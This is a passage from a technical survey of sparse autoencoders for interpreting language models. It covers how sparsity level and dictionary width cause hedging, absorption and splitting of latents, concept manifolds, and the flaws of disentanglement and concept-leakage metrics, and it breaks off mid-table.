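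A case with two concepts and one active latent shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the first concept occurs alone in 40% of texts and together with the second in another 40%, always at strength 1. A latent that points along the first concept misses the second, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the latent mixes the two concepts in the ratio 60 to 40, the error falls to 0.15. A dictionary with one latent for the first concept and another for the pair would have no error, but its second latent would still be a mixture.

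Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved a version for any number of concepts. Tilting a latent by a small amount ε towards a second concept adds error on texts without that concept, and this error grows as ε². On texts where the second concept is present but the sparsity limit keeps its latent inactive, the tilt reduces the error in proportion to ε. For a small enough tilt the reduction is larger than the increase, so training leaves the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The proof omits the constant offset b and predicts positive mixing even for uncorrelated concepts, which the experiments did not find. The offset can probably make up for the average strength of the concepts whose latents are kept inactive, in which case mixing would reduce the error only when concepts are correlated.

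The damage is also hard to undo. When L0 started at 2 and gradually rose to the correct value of 11, many latents were still wrong at the end of training. Starting at 20 and lowering L0 to 11 worked.

### Finding the right number

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, although in the larger test an autoencoder with an L0 of 18 still learned many latents correctly. The mixing probably happens because the limit leaves too many ways to reconstruct a text. If a text expresses 11 concepts and 18 latents may be active, the autoencoder can use clean latents or a larger number of mixed ones. With no limit, the rotation problem would return.

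Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's vectors, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the dictionary. They average the absolute cosine between every pair of directions. Latents that have taken in some of the same concept point in more similar directions. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with a third concept, their cosine with each other is 0.09. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true with the 50 concepts packed into 40 dimensions.

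In BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of over 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents also did best near that point. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-1B. Above 200, similarity was nearly flat for one Gemma layer, so the test is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one.

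One L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK when L0 was high. The researchers estimate that layer 12 of Gemma needs an L0 of 200 to 250, but most of the public autoencoders they looked up have an L0 below 100. Since two different measures agree, many public autoencoders are probably too sparse, at least for the few layers tested.

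However, raising L0 can make latents less consistent across paraphrases. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. In TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, fairly rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors) stayed active 64.5% of the time on average when k was 32, but only 49.7% when k was 128, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. At a high k, many pre-activations are close to the cut-off, so a small change in wording can alter which of them are in the top k.

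Huang and colleagues added a loss term that takes the latents active on the original text and keeps them ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This increased the stability of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points and hardly affected reconstruction. Some of these latents may track the wording itself, and those should switch off when the text is paraphrased. It is also unclear how much of this instability carries over to JumpReLU, where latents do not compete for places.

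### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A dictionary may also have fewer latents than there are concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging* how a latent then includes parts of concepts that have no latent of their own, which they call *hedging*.

Suppose 30% of texts mention dogs but not poodles, 10% mention poodles and therefore dogs, and the dictionary has one latent. If the latent points along the dog concept, it misses the poodle concept in 10% of texts, and the average squared error is 0.10. The best single latent is tilted about 17 degrees towards poodles and has an error of 0.07. The tilt adds some error on texts that mention dogs but not poodles, but it removes more error from texts that mention poodles.

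The incentive to hedge comes from the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not necessarily help. In experiments, raising the L1 penalty did not remove hedging when one concept implied the other, because the mixed latent fires on the same texts as the clean one. A strong penalty did remove it when the two concepts were only weakly correlated and the second sometimes occurred alone. When the concepts were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the missing concept, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

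To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had held parts of the missing concepts, those parts should move to the new latents. The old latents' directions did shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was largest in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents but persisted at 65,536. One new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

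### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary reduces hedging, but it also changes what the latents stand for. A latent for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one, which is known as *feature splitting*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a token, a concept with indisputable labels. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of tokens and trained a probe for each letter on the model's vectors at those tokens. They looked for matching latents in the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

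One of these dictionaries has two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03. Such a split does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and together cover the letter.

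*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In another of the dictionaries, one latent appears to represent "starts with S" (F1 score 0.81), but it doesn't fire on the token *short*. A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Switching it off had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S component from its direction.

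Counting active latents shows why training favours this arrangement.

| Token | Separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" | S direction merged into the "short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| *short* | 2 active | 1 active |
| any other token starting with S | 1 active | 1 active |
| any other token | 0 active | 0 active |

Both codes reconstruct these concepts perfectly, but the merged one uses fewer active latents. In the researchers' artificial version, a general concept is active in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. An average of 0.30 latents are active per input with separate latents, and 0.25 with the merged code. The L1 penalty also favours merging, as it favoured a spare latent for a pair of concepts in the earlier calculation. The autoencoder learned the merged code for these two concepts but kept the independent ones separate.

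Every other S word with its own latent offers a similar saving, and a wide dictionary has room for more such words. The researchers accordingly found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, and some in every dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders on other language models. Their count is probably too low because it only includes cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates, and it doesn't work beyond layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later token.

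No dictionary matched the probes. At a low L0, the letter latents tended to have few false alarms but many misses, and the reverse was true at a high L0. The best L0 was about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, although it varied between letters. That is well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, so the best L0 may depend on which concept someone wants to detect. Absorption matters most when a miss has serious consequences. For example, a latent that seems to detect deceptive text could fail to activate on certain kinds of deception, and the texts that activate it most would not reveal this.

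### Matryoshka losses

Hedging and absorption call for opposite changes to the width of a dictionary, and they affect a general latent in opposite ways.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | reconstruction error | sparsity |
| Worse in | narrow dictionaries | wide dictionaries |
| Related concepts | any correlation is enough | one implies the other |
| Encoder of the general latent | adds some of the specific concept | subtracts the specific concept |
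| Direction of the general latent | takes in some of the specific concept | stays clean |

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train narrow and wide dictionaries together. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the vector without any help, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up all of these errors:

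‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ latents. An L1 version also adds a penalty at each level.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" and only a larger one has a latent for "short". On the token *short*, the smallest dictionary can represent the S but not the word, which leaves a squared error of 1. If absorption stopped the S latent from firing, the smallest dictionary would miss both concepts and its error would rise to 2. The extra error can outweigh the benefit of having fewer active latents.

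According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka autoencoders tend to do best or nearly best at reading a concept from a few latents and at removing a chosen concept. Their results hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows, but their nested structure doesn't guarantee that different training runs produce the same useful latents.

It also makes hedging worse, because the inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each level's error its own weight so that the positive component from hedging and the negative one from absorption could cancel out. In an artificial example with one general and three specific concepts, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. A factor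 of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary and a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on three measures: splitting, reading concepts from a few latents, and removing one concept without disturbing others. On another test of concept removal, higher factors did better, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They don't expect a single set of weights to suit every concept. The method also has to compute a reconstruction for every level at each training step.

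### Penalties on overlap and structure

A more direct approach is to penalize directions for overlapping. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds this term to the loss of a TopK autoencoder, where the sum covers all pairs of directions:

λ × Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

OrtSAE, a 2025 design, also penalizes similar directions. In the artificial example of absorption, the merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, so merging would incur a large penalty. In Gemma, however, the "short" latent's cosine with the S probe was only 0.12 (0.014 when squared), so a penalty on squared overlap may do little to prevent cases like this one.

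The penalty also conflicts with superposition. If the model itself stores two concepts in overlapping directions, pushing their latents apart makes those latents less accurate. The full sum also takes a lot of compute, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes the overlap between one latent's encoder weights and another latent's dictionary direction. The total loss is the reconstruction error plus λ₁ times this overlap plus λ₂ times a small L1 penalty on latents outside the top k. The overlap term was meant to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for dogs, and the clearest gain was that far fewer latents died. The term alone cannot rule out absorption. In the merged code, the encoder weights of the general latent are the general direction minus the specific one, while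 the merged direction is their sum. If the two concept directions are perpendicular and equally long, so are their difference and sum, and the merged code has no overlap to penalize. The paper applies the term only to its top-level latents and handles more specific concepts at a lower level.

Other penalties allow for concepts that depend on each other. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, split the code into two parts, z = S + R, and minimize

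‖x − x̂‖² + λ(Σ |Sᵢ|ᵖ + γ‖R‖*)

The first penalty keeps S sparse. The second, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of R's singular values, which is small when R consists of a few patterns that many latents share. R is meant to represent what related concepts have in common. The researchers compared this design with three others, including TopK and BatchTopK, on Pythia models of three sizes and 27 two-way concepts. For each concept, they searched for the latent that best matched a supervised estimate of the concept's probability. The structured design had the highest average correlations and also reconstructed the vectors better.

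All the correlations were below 0.8, even though the search picked the best latent for each concept. The design also has an extra setting, γ. A penalty on shared patterns doesn't limit how many latents are active, so R could make the code dense again.

### Concepts that fill curves

The failures so far involve concepts that each have a single direction. But the days of the week form a circle, and other concepts lie on curves or surfaces. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* which shapes each type of encoder can pick out with a single latent.

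| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Concepts it can separate | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary can divide from the rest | can adapt, since the number of active latents varies |
| TopK | a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin | those that differ in angle | cannot adapt, since k is fixed |

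TopK compares pre-activations with each other. If we ignore the offsets, doubling a vector doubles all its pre-activations and leaves their order unchanged. TopK would therefore have trouble with concepts that a model encodes in a vector's length. Hindupur and colleagues designed another encoder, *SpaDE*, to handle both curved boundaries and varying dimensions, and report that it found concepts the others missed. They conclude that no single type of autoencoder suits all concepts.

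Sparsity also favours splitting a curve into separate latents. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle in a plane. Three non-negative latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reach every point in the plane, but most days then need two active latents. With a separate latent for each day, every day needs only one. This second code is sparser, but it doesn't show that Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than to Saturday.

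In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-8B for *manifolds*, which are smooth shapes, such as curves or surfaces, along which a concept varies. They found them for age, temperature, colour, days and years. These shapes also matter to the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved a vector from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

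They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, and the same group is active at every point.
- In *shattering*, different latents cover different pieces of the shape and are rarely active together.
- In *dilution*, many latents overlap, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the shape.

On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes, TopK autoencoders shattered the shapes at low k, captured them best at a k of around 4, and diluted them at higher values. Learning the correct dictionary again depended on choosing the right L0.

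The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. None of them captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupies, which suggests dilution. But individual latents still specialized. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, firing once every decade, while others responded to the decade. Someone looking at only one of these latents would not see that the model represents time as a continuous quantity. Steering with a single latent could also push the vector off the curve, to a point that may not correspond to any year.

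Similar directions are no reliable guide to which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and found that the cosines between directions did not separate the concepts. How the latents fire together was more informative. The researchers fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists developed for magnets, to records of which latents are on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1). The probability of a pattern is proportional to

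exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum is over pairs of latents. The hᵢ account for how often each latent fires, and the Jᵢⱼ measure how strongly two latents affect each other once the rest are taken into account. A strongly positive value suggests that two latents jointly span a shape, and a strongly negative one that they cover different pieces of it. Both kinds of pair belong in the same group.

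Without labels, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that the researchers had not looked for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, grouping doesn't repair the latents, and a latent that responds to several concepts can link unrelated groups. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround until autoencoders can learn whole shapes.

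Curves also make overlap a less reliable sign of mixing. If seven latents each represent one day, evenly spaced on a circle centred on the origin, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A penalty on overlap would push them apart, and in the decoder-similarity test their overlap would count as evidence of a badly chosen L0, even though each latent represents exactly one day.

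## Scores that compare latents with labelled concepts

When the concepts in each text are labelled, researchers can compare latents with concepts directly instead of inferring separation from sparsity or from the angles between directions. Several scores summarize this comparison as a number, but their results for the same code can conflict completely, mostly because they measure different properties: whether each latent represents only one concept, whether only one latent represents each concept, or whether all the concepts can be recovered from the code.

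### Matching each concept with a latent

Joshi and colleagues used the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) for the Sparse Shift Autoencoder. It is the most common score in research on identifiable methods. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers from that field, and 25 relied on the MCC.

The MCC is the average absolute correlation, over a set of texts, between each concept and the latent paired with it. Each concept is paired with a different latent to maximize the total absolute correlation. Pairing is necessary because the order of latents is arbitrary. Some versions, as Mueller and colleagues describe, use the most correlated latent for each concept instead, which allows one latent to count for more than one concept.

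An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a latent that is a rescaled copy of it. Spare latents don't enter the average, so they can still be duplicates or mixtures. Lower values are easy to misread because a code that mixes two concepts as thoroughly as possible can still have an MCC of 0.71. This happens in the sum-and-difference code for tense and voice, where each latent has a correlation of 0.71 with each concept if the two concepts are independent and balanced.

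### Which latents a probe relies on

The DCI-ES framework of Eastwood and colleagues has separate scores for disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness, plus one for size. One trains a probe to predict each concept from the whole code and records how much each latent contributes. These importances come from the weights of a linear model with an L1 penalty, for example, or from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For each concept they sum to 1. Suppose three latents have these importances for two concepts:

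| | Tense | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 1 |

*Disentanglement* looks along the rows. One rescales a latent's importances to sum to 1, calls them p₁ to p_K for the K concepts, and computes

1 + p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K

with logarithms to base K. The result is 1 if the latent matters for a single concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to latents with more total importance. Here every latent matters for only one concept, so disentanglement is 1.

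*Completeness* applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm. Voice depends on one latent, so it scores 1. Tense depends equally on two of the three latents, so it scores 1 − log₃ 2, or 0.37. The average is 0.68.

The base of the logarithm greatly affects completeness scores for sparse autoencoders. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, an even split between two latents gives a completeness of 0.93, and one between ten gives 0.76. Comparing completeness across dictionaries of different sizes is therefore misleading.

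*Informativeness* is 1 minus the probe's prediction error, and it requires a probe with enough capacity to extract everything the code contains. *Explicitness* measures how much of that capacity is necessary. Eastwood and colleagues train probes of increasing capacity, such as random forests with deeper trees, and plot loss against capacity. Suppose capacities of 1, 2 and 3 give losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and guessing without the code gives a loss of 1. The area under this curve is 0.45. If the loss fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the same range, the area would be 1, so explicitness is 1 − 0.45/1 = 0.55.

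Explicitness is 1 if the weakest probe does as well as any other. A code with no information about the concept also scores 1, because all probes do equally badly on it. Explicitness also tends to rise with the size of the code. On images with seven factors, it was 0.71 for an autoencoder with seven latents and 0.93 for one with 500. A high value is therefore unsurprising for a dictionary with thousands of latents.

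Suppose there are as many latents as concepts and the weakest probe is linear. Perfect scores for disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness then imply that the latents match the concepts up to order and sign. If only informativeness and explicitness are perfect, the latents could still be any invertible linear mixture of the concepts. Impurity and leakage scores for concept bottleneck models are based on how much a latent named for one concept reveals about other concepts.

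### The gap between the two best latents

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For the *mutual information gap* (MIG), Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, find the two latents that have the most information about a concept and compute

(I_best − I_second) / H

where H is the concept's entropy, the most information that any latent could have about it. The MIG is the average over concepts. Chen and colleagues use the gap instead of the highest value because several latents can each have a good deal of information about a concept, either because the code is rotated or because it contains duplicates. In the example above, the gap for tense is zero if latents 1 and 2 carry equal information.

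In practice, one has to estimate the information from samples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a common method, which uses 10,000 examples and sorts each latent's values into 20 bins. This method works poorly for sparse latents because equal-width bins can put weak activity in the same bin as zero.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduces the *separated attribute predictability* (SAP) score, which uses prediction instead of mutual information. Each latent is used alone to predict each concept, and the concept's score is the difference between the best and second-best results. Results are measured by the share of variance explained for continuous concepts and by accuracy averaged over the classes for categorical ones. Kumar and colleagues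 acknowledge that a latent can capture two concepts even when the SAP score is high, and that disentanglement can be good even when the score is low.

The MIG has the same limitation. In *FAVAE* (2019), it became large when a single latent captured all the factors. Both gaps test whether each concept is encoded in a single latent, but not whether that latent also encodes other concepts. The table applies the definitions to five codes for tense and voice, assuming that tense and voice are independent and balanced and that equally useful latents get equal importance.

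| Code | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two identical latents for tense, one for voice | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Regular past, irregular past (equally common), voice | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sum and difference | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One latent with a level for each combination, one constant latent | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

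The last code has a single latent for everything, but it gets a perfect MIG and twice the SAP score of the clean code. Its SAP score is higher because Kumar and colleagues count a constant latent as 0 by convention, whereas a latent that carries no information about a two-way concept still predicts it with 50% accuracy.

### Probes limited to k latents

Only the MCC distinguishes the second code in the table from the third. The difference matters in practice because removing one of two identical latents loses nothing, while removing the latent for regular verbs loses half of the past-tense sentences. *k-sparse probing*, which measures how well a linear probe can detect a concept using at most k latents, also reveals the difference. The probe needs only k = 1 when the latents are identical, but k = 2 when regular and irregular verbs have separate latents.

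Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied this method to the neurons of seven Pythia models and over 100 concepts. Finding the best k units is NP-hard, so they mostly relied on shortcuts. One ranks units by the difference between their average activity with and without the concept. Another trains a probe, keeps the units with the largest weights, and repeats with fewer units each time. For small k, they could also find the best units exactly. They always retrained the probe on the selected units and tested it on new examples.

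The reported F1 score combines precision and recall, which are more informative separately. *Precision* is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that it detects. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall suggests a broader concept or a unit that mixes several concepts. F1 also needs a baseline, since always predicting "past" gives 0.67 if half of the sentences are in the past tense.

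k-sparse probing tests whether a concept is recoverable and how many latents that takes. It doesn't test whether those latents also respond to other concepts. The latent with a level for each combination would pass for tense with k = 1 if both past-tense levels were above both present-tense ones.

### Two ideal codes with different marks

Zhang and colleagues compared six scores on two codes for the four-letter sequences from their decoder experiment. Both codes are disentangled by construction, with no latent responding to more than one letter. One code has one latent per letter and the other has two.

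| Score (out of 100) | One latent per letter | Two latents per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | 100 | 100 |
| Kim and Mnih | 100 | 100 |
| Ridgeway and Mozer (modularity) | 100 | 100 |
| MIG | 81 | 6 |
| Eastwood and Williams (DCI) | 66 | 63 |
| SAP | 5 | 4 |

The MIG correctly falls from 81 to 6, because the second code has two latents for every concept. Whether using two latents is a fault depends on the purpose. An angle, for example, needs both a sine and a cosine.

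The first code's scores are more worrying, since by the metrics' definitions they should be the highest possible. Binning probably explains the MIG score. When the random values for a letter's 20 variants are sorted into 20 equal bins, some share a bin, and the expected loss of information lowers the score to about 81. The SAP score may be low because Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each latent, and such a classifier can be poor at separating 20 values along one line. The DCI score comes from a random forest, where each split is often chosen from only a few latents, so irrelevant latents can receive some importance. The paper's appendix also appears to swap the formulas for disentanglement and completeness, but a fall of only three points fits disentanglement better, because splitting every letter in two should reduce ideal completeness by a third.

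Zhang and colleagues suggest trying the Higgins score first for text, because it agreed best with the other scores overall. To compute it, one draws pairs of texts that share the value of one concept and averages the absolute differences between their codes. A simple classifier then predicts from this average which concept the pairs share. On images of simple shapes, however, Kumar and colleagues found that a model with a Higgins score of 95.7 separated the factors better than one with a score of 98.7, which they saw by changing one latent at a time. The SAP score also favoured the model with the lower Higgins score, giving it 0.55 and the other 0.19.

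### Testing the scores on constructed codes

*Who Guards the Guardians?* examines the scores more systematically. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues drew random values for known concepts, usually five concepts and 1,000 samples, and computed codes from these values with fixed formulas instead of training encoders. Any misleading result therefore comes from the score, not from training. They focused on the MCC, disentanglement from DCI, and R², the share of the concepts' variance that a probe can explain from the whole code.

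| Condition | MCC | Disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated concepts | near 1 even for mixed codes | near 0 for mixed codes | stable |
| Concepts missing from the code | stays at 1 | conflicting results | falls |
| More latents than concepts | falls if a concept needs several latents | rises for linear mixtures | falls for some nonlinear codes |
| Random code, few samples | high | somewhat too high | near 0 |

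A formula from the paper shows how correlation inflates the MCC. Suppose that each of two latents holds its own concept plus ε times the other, and that the concepts have a correlation of ρ. Each latent's correlation with its own concept is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For ε = 0.5, this value is 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9, although the code is equally mixed in both cases. The MIG, by contrast, is too low when concepts are correlated. For a perfect code, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99, since each latent then also carries information about the other concepts.

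The researchers count the near-zero disentanglement scores of mixed codes as a failure of the metric, because these codes preserve all the information. This seems harsh, since the mixtures were built with random rotations, which spread each concept over all the latents. Such a code should score low on a test for one concept per latent.

Extra latents cause a more serious problem for the disentanglement score. When the latents were linear mixtures of the concepts, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as concepts to about 0.80 with ten times as many. With so many mixtures, a few presumably come close to a single concept, and the probe relies on those. Sparse autoencoders usually have far more latents than there are labelled concepts, so a high score is weak evidence that their latents are disentangled.

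The paper proves that disentanglement stays at 1 in large samples when the code lacks some concepts, but its experiments show a decline. The difference may come from how one scales the importances. If they must sum to 1 for every concept, a missing concept spreads meaningless importance over all the latents and lowers the score. Without this rule, the missing concept drops out of the average. The MCC stayed at 1 even when the code kept one of ten concepts, because it averaged only over matched pairs.

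With few samples, even random numbers can get a high MCC, because the matching picks out the largest chance correlations. Random numbers scored about 0.3 when there were a tenth as many latents as samples, and 0.83 when there were half as many. The researchers therefore call the MCC unreliable when the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. By that standard, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would require over 160,000 labelled texts.

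Their own formula suggests that this rule is too strict for large dictionaries. The formula puts the chance level at roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m latents and n samples, which is 0.48 for 10 latents and 20 samples. For 16,384 latents, it is 0.14 with 1,000 samples and 0.04 with 10,000. However, the formula assumes that chance correlations follow a bell curve, which is false for latents that are active on only a few of the texts. Scoring a random code of the same size and sparsity on the same texts is a safer way to estimate the chance level.

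R² is the most reliable of the three scores, but it can only confirm that a code contains the concepts, not that it separates them, because it is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of them. All three scores are reliable when the concepts are independent and there are as many latents as concepts. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend using several scores when there are more latents than concepts, because no single score works for every kind of code. They tested only continuous concepts and did not include SAP or k-sparse probing, so their results may not apply exactly to text, where most labelled concepts have just a few values.

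### Scores that need no concept labels

*Automated interpretation* replaces labels with short descriptions that a language model writes after reading texts that strongly activate a latent. A model then uses each description to predict where the latent will be active in other texts, and the score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual activity. This works for thousands of latents without anyone listing concepts in advance.

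A latent can score perfectly and still mix concepts, because its description can mention more than one concept. Testing latents one at a time also can't detect duplicates or concepts that the whole dictionary misses. Ten latents that each cover a tenth of the past-tense verbs could all score highly.

Decoder similarity, the average absolute cosine between dictionary directions, can be low even when the directions mix concepts completely. For example, rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes each an equal mix of both concepts, but the directions remain perpendicular, so the average stays at zero.

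One can also compute the MCC between matched latents from two training runs. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) does this to check whether a method learns the same representation from different random starts. A low MCC means that at least one run did not find the true concepts, but a high MCC is less informative because both runs may have learned the same mixture of concepts.

### What a text researcher needs

Most of these scores require texts labelled for every concept under study. The Higgins score also requires fixing the value of one concept and drawing many texts in which everything else varies. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons per concept, each with two groups of 64 codes, or 128,000 draws per concept. For the MIG, SAP and DCI scores, they used about 10,000 codes per concept. Zhang's and Mueller's groups both wrote grammars because generating sentences makes samples of this size practical.

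When a concept has several values, Mueller and colleagues turn each value into its own yes-or-no concept before computing the MCC, so that "science" and "fantasy" can match different latents. They average over each concept's values first, then over concepts. But the new concepts are correlated, because a sentence in the science domain can't also be in the fantasy domain. With four equally common domains, the correlation between any two is −⅓, so the conversion itself makes the concepts less independent, although the MCC requires independence.

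For natural text, the choice of negative examples largely determines what a score means. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a "politician" latent. If the negative examples are random words, a latent for people in general will score well. If they are all names of non-politicians, a latent for anything political will score just as well. The negative examples should include both other people and political terms that aren't names.

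Labels often apply to a whole text, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a code for every token. Averaging a latent's activations over the text dilutes the signal if it fires on one decisive word, while taking the maximum lets a single accidental activation count as much as a real one. Both also hide which tokens the latent responds to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging over French passages can't distinguish a latent for French nouns from one for French verbs.

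## Measuring leakage between concepts in bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model can predict every named concept correctly and still encode information about one concept in the value of another. Many of these models pass *soft* concept values, such as probabilities between 0 and 1, to the final layer. Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a value falls, so the exact value can carry information about other concepts or the label.

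Suppose a classifier for restaurant reviews has two concepts, "good food" and "good service", and a review counts as positive only if it praises both. The classifier might produce these food scores:

| Review | Food score | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| good food, good service | 0.95 | positive |
| good food, bad service | 0.70 | negative |
| bad food, good service | 0.30 | negative |
| bad food, bad service | 0.05 | negative |

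Its accuracy on food is 100%. But the food score also reveals whether the reviewer liked the service, and the final layer could get every verdict right from this score alone, by classifying a review as positive when the score is above 0.8. Someone reading the explanation would conclude that service didn't matter. And if a user raised the 0.70 to 1 because the food was good, the verdict would wrongly change to positive.

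Text bottleneck models that score concepts by the similarity between a review and a phrase may be especially prone to leakage. A cheerful review is probably more similar to "good food" than a grumpy one is, regardless of what either says about the food.

### Impurity compared with the true concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed two scores for this problem. For the *oracle impurity score* (OIS), they train a small neural network for each pair of concepts, which predicts true concept j from the learned value of concept i. They measure its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then they do the same using the true label of concept i as the input. With k concepts, this gives two k × k tables of AUCs, and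 the score is

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the tables)

If the four kinds of review are equally common, the true food label is unrelated to service, so its AUC for predicting service is 0.5. The food score has an AUC of 1 because service can be predicted perfectly from it. If the service score has no leakage, this is the only difference between the tables, and the OIS is 0.5.

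In real reviews, good food and good service tend to go together. If the true food label predicts service with an AUC of 0.7, a perfect food score will too. A measure that required concepts to be independent would penalize this correlation, even in human labels. The OIS instead compares the learned score's AUC with the true label's, and here the difference is zero. However, because the OIS squares the differences, a learned concept with too little information also raises it, so poor learning can look like impurity.

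The *niche impurity score* (NIS) is meant to detect information spread over several learned concepts. For each true concept, one masks the learned concepts whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold (its *niche*) and measures the AUC of a classifier that predicts the true concept from the rest. The NIS is the average AUC over all true concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. It doesn't subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, so correlations between them can raise the score even when the learned concepts have no leakage.

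Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these scores with older scores on two artificial codes for five correlated concepts. In the clean code, each present concept had a random value between 0.95 and 1, and each absent one had a value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure code, they divided both ranges into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so any single value revealed all five concepts.

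| Score (out of 100) | Better if | Clean code | Impure code |
|---|---|---|---|
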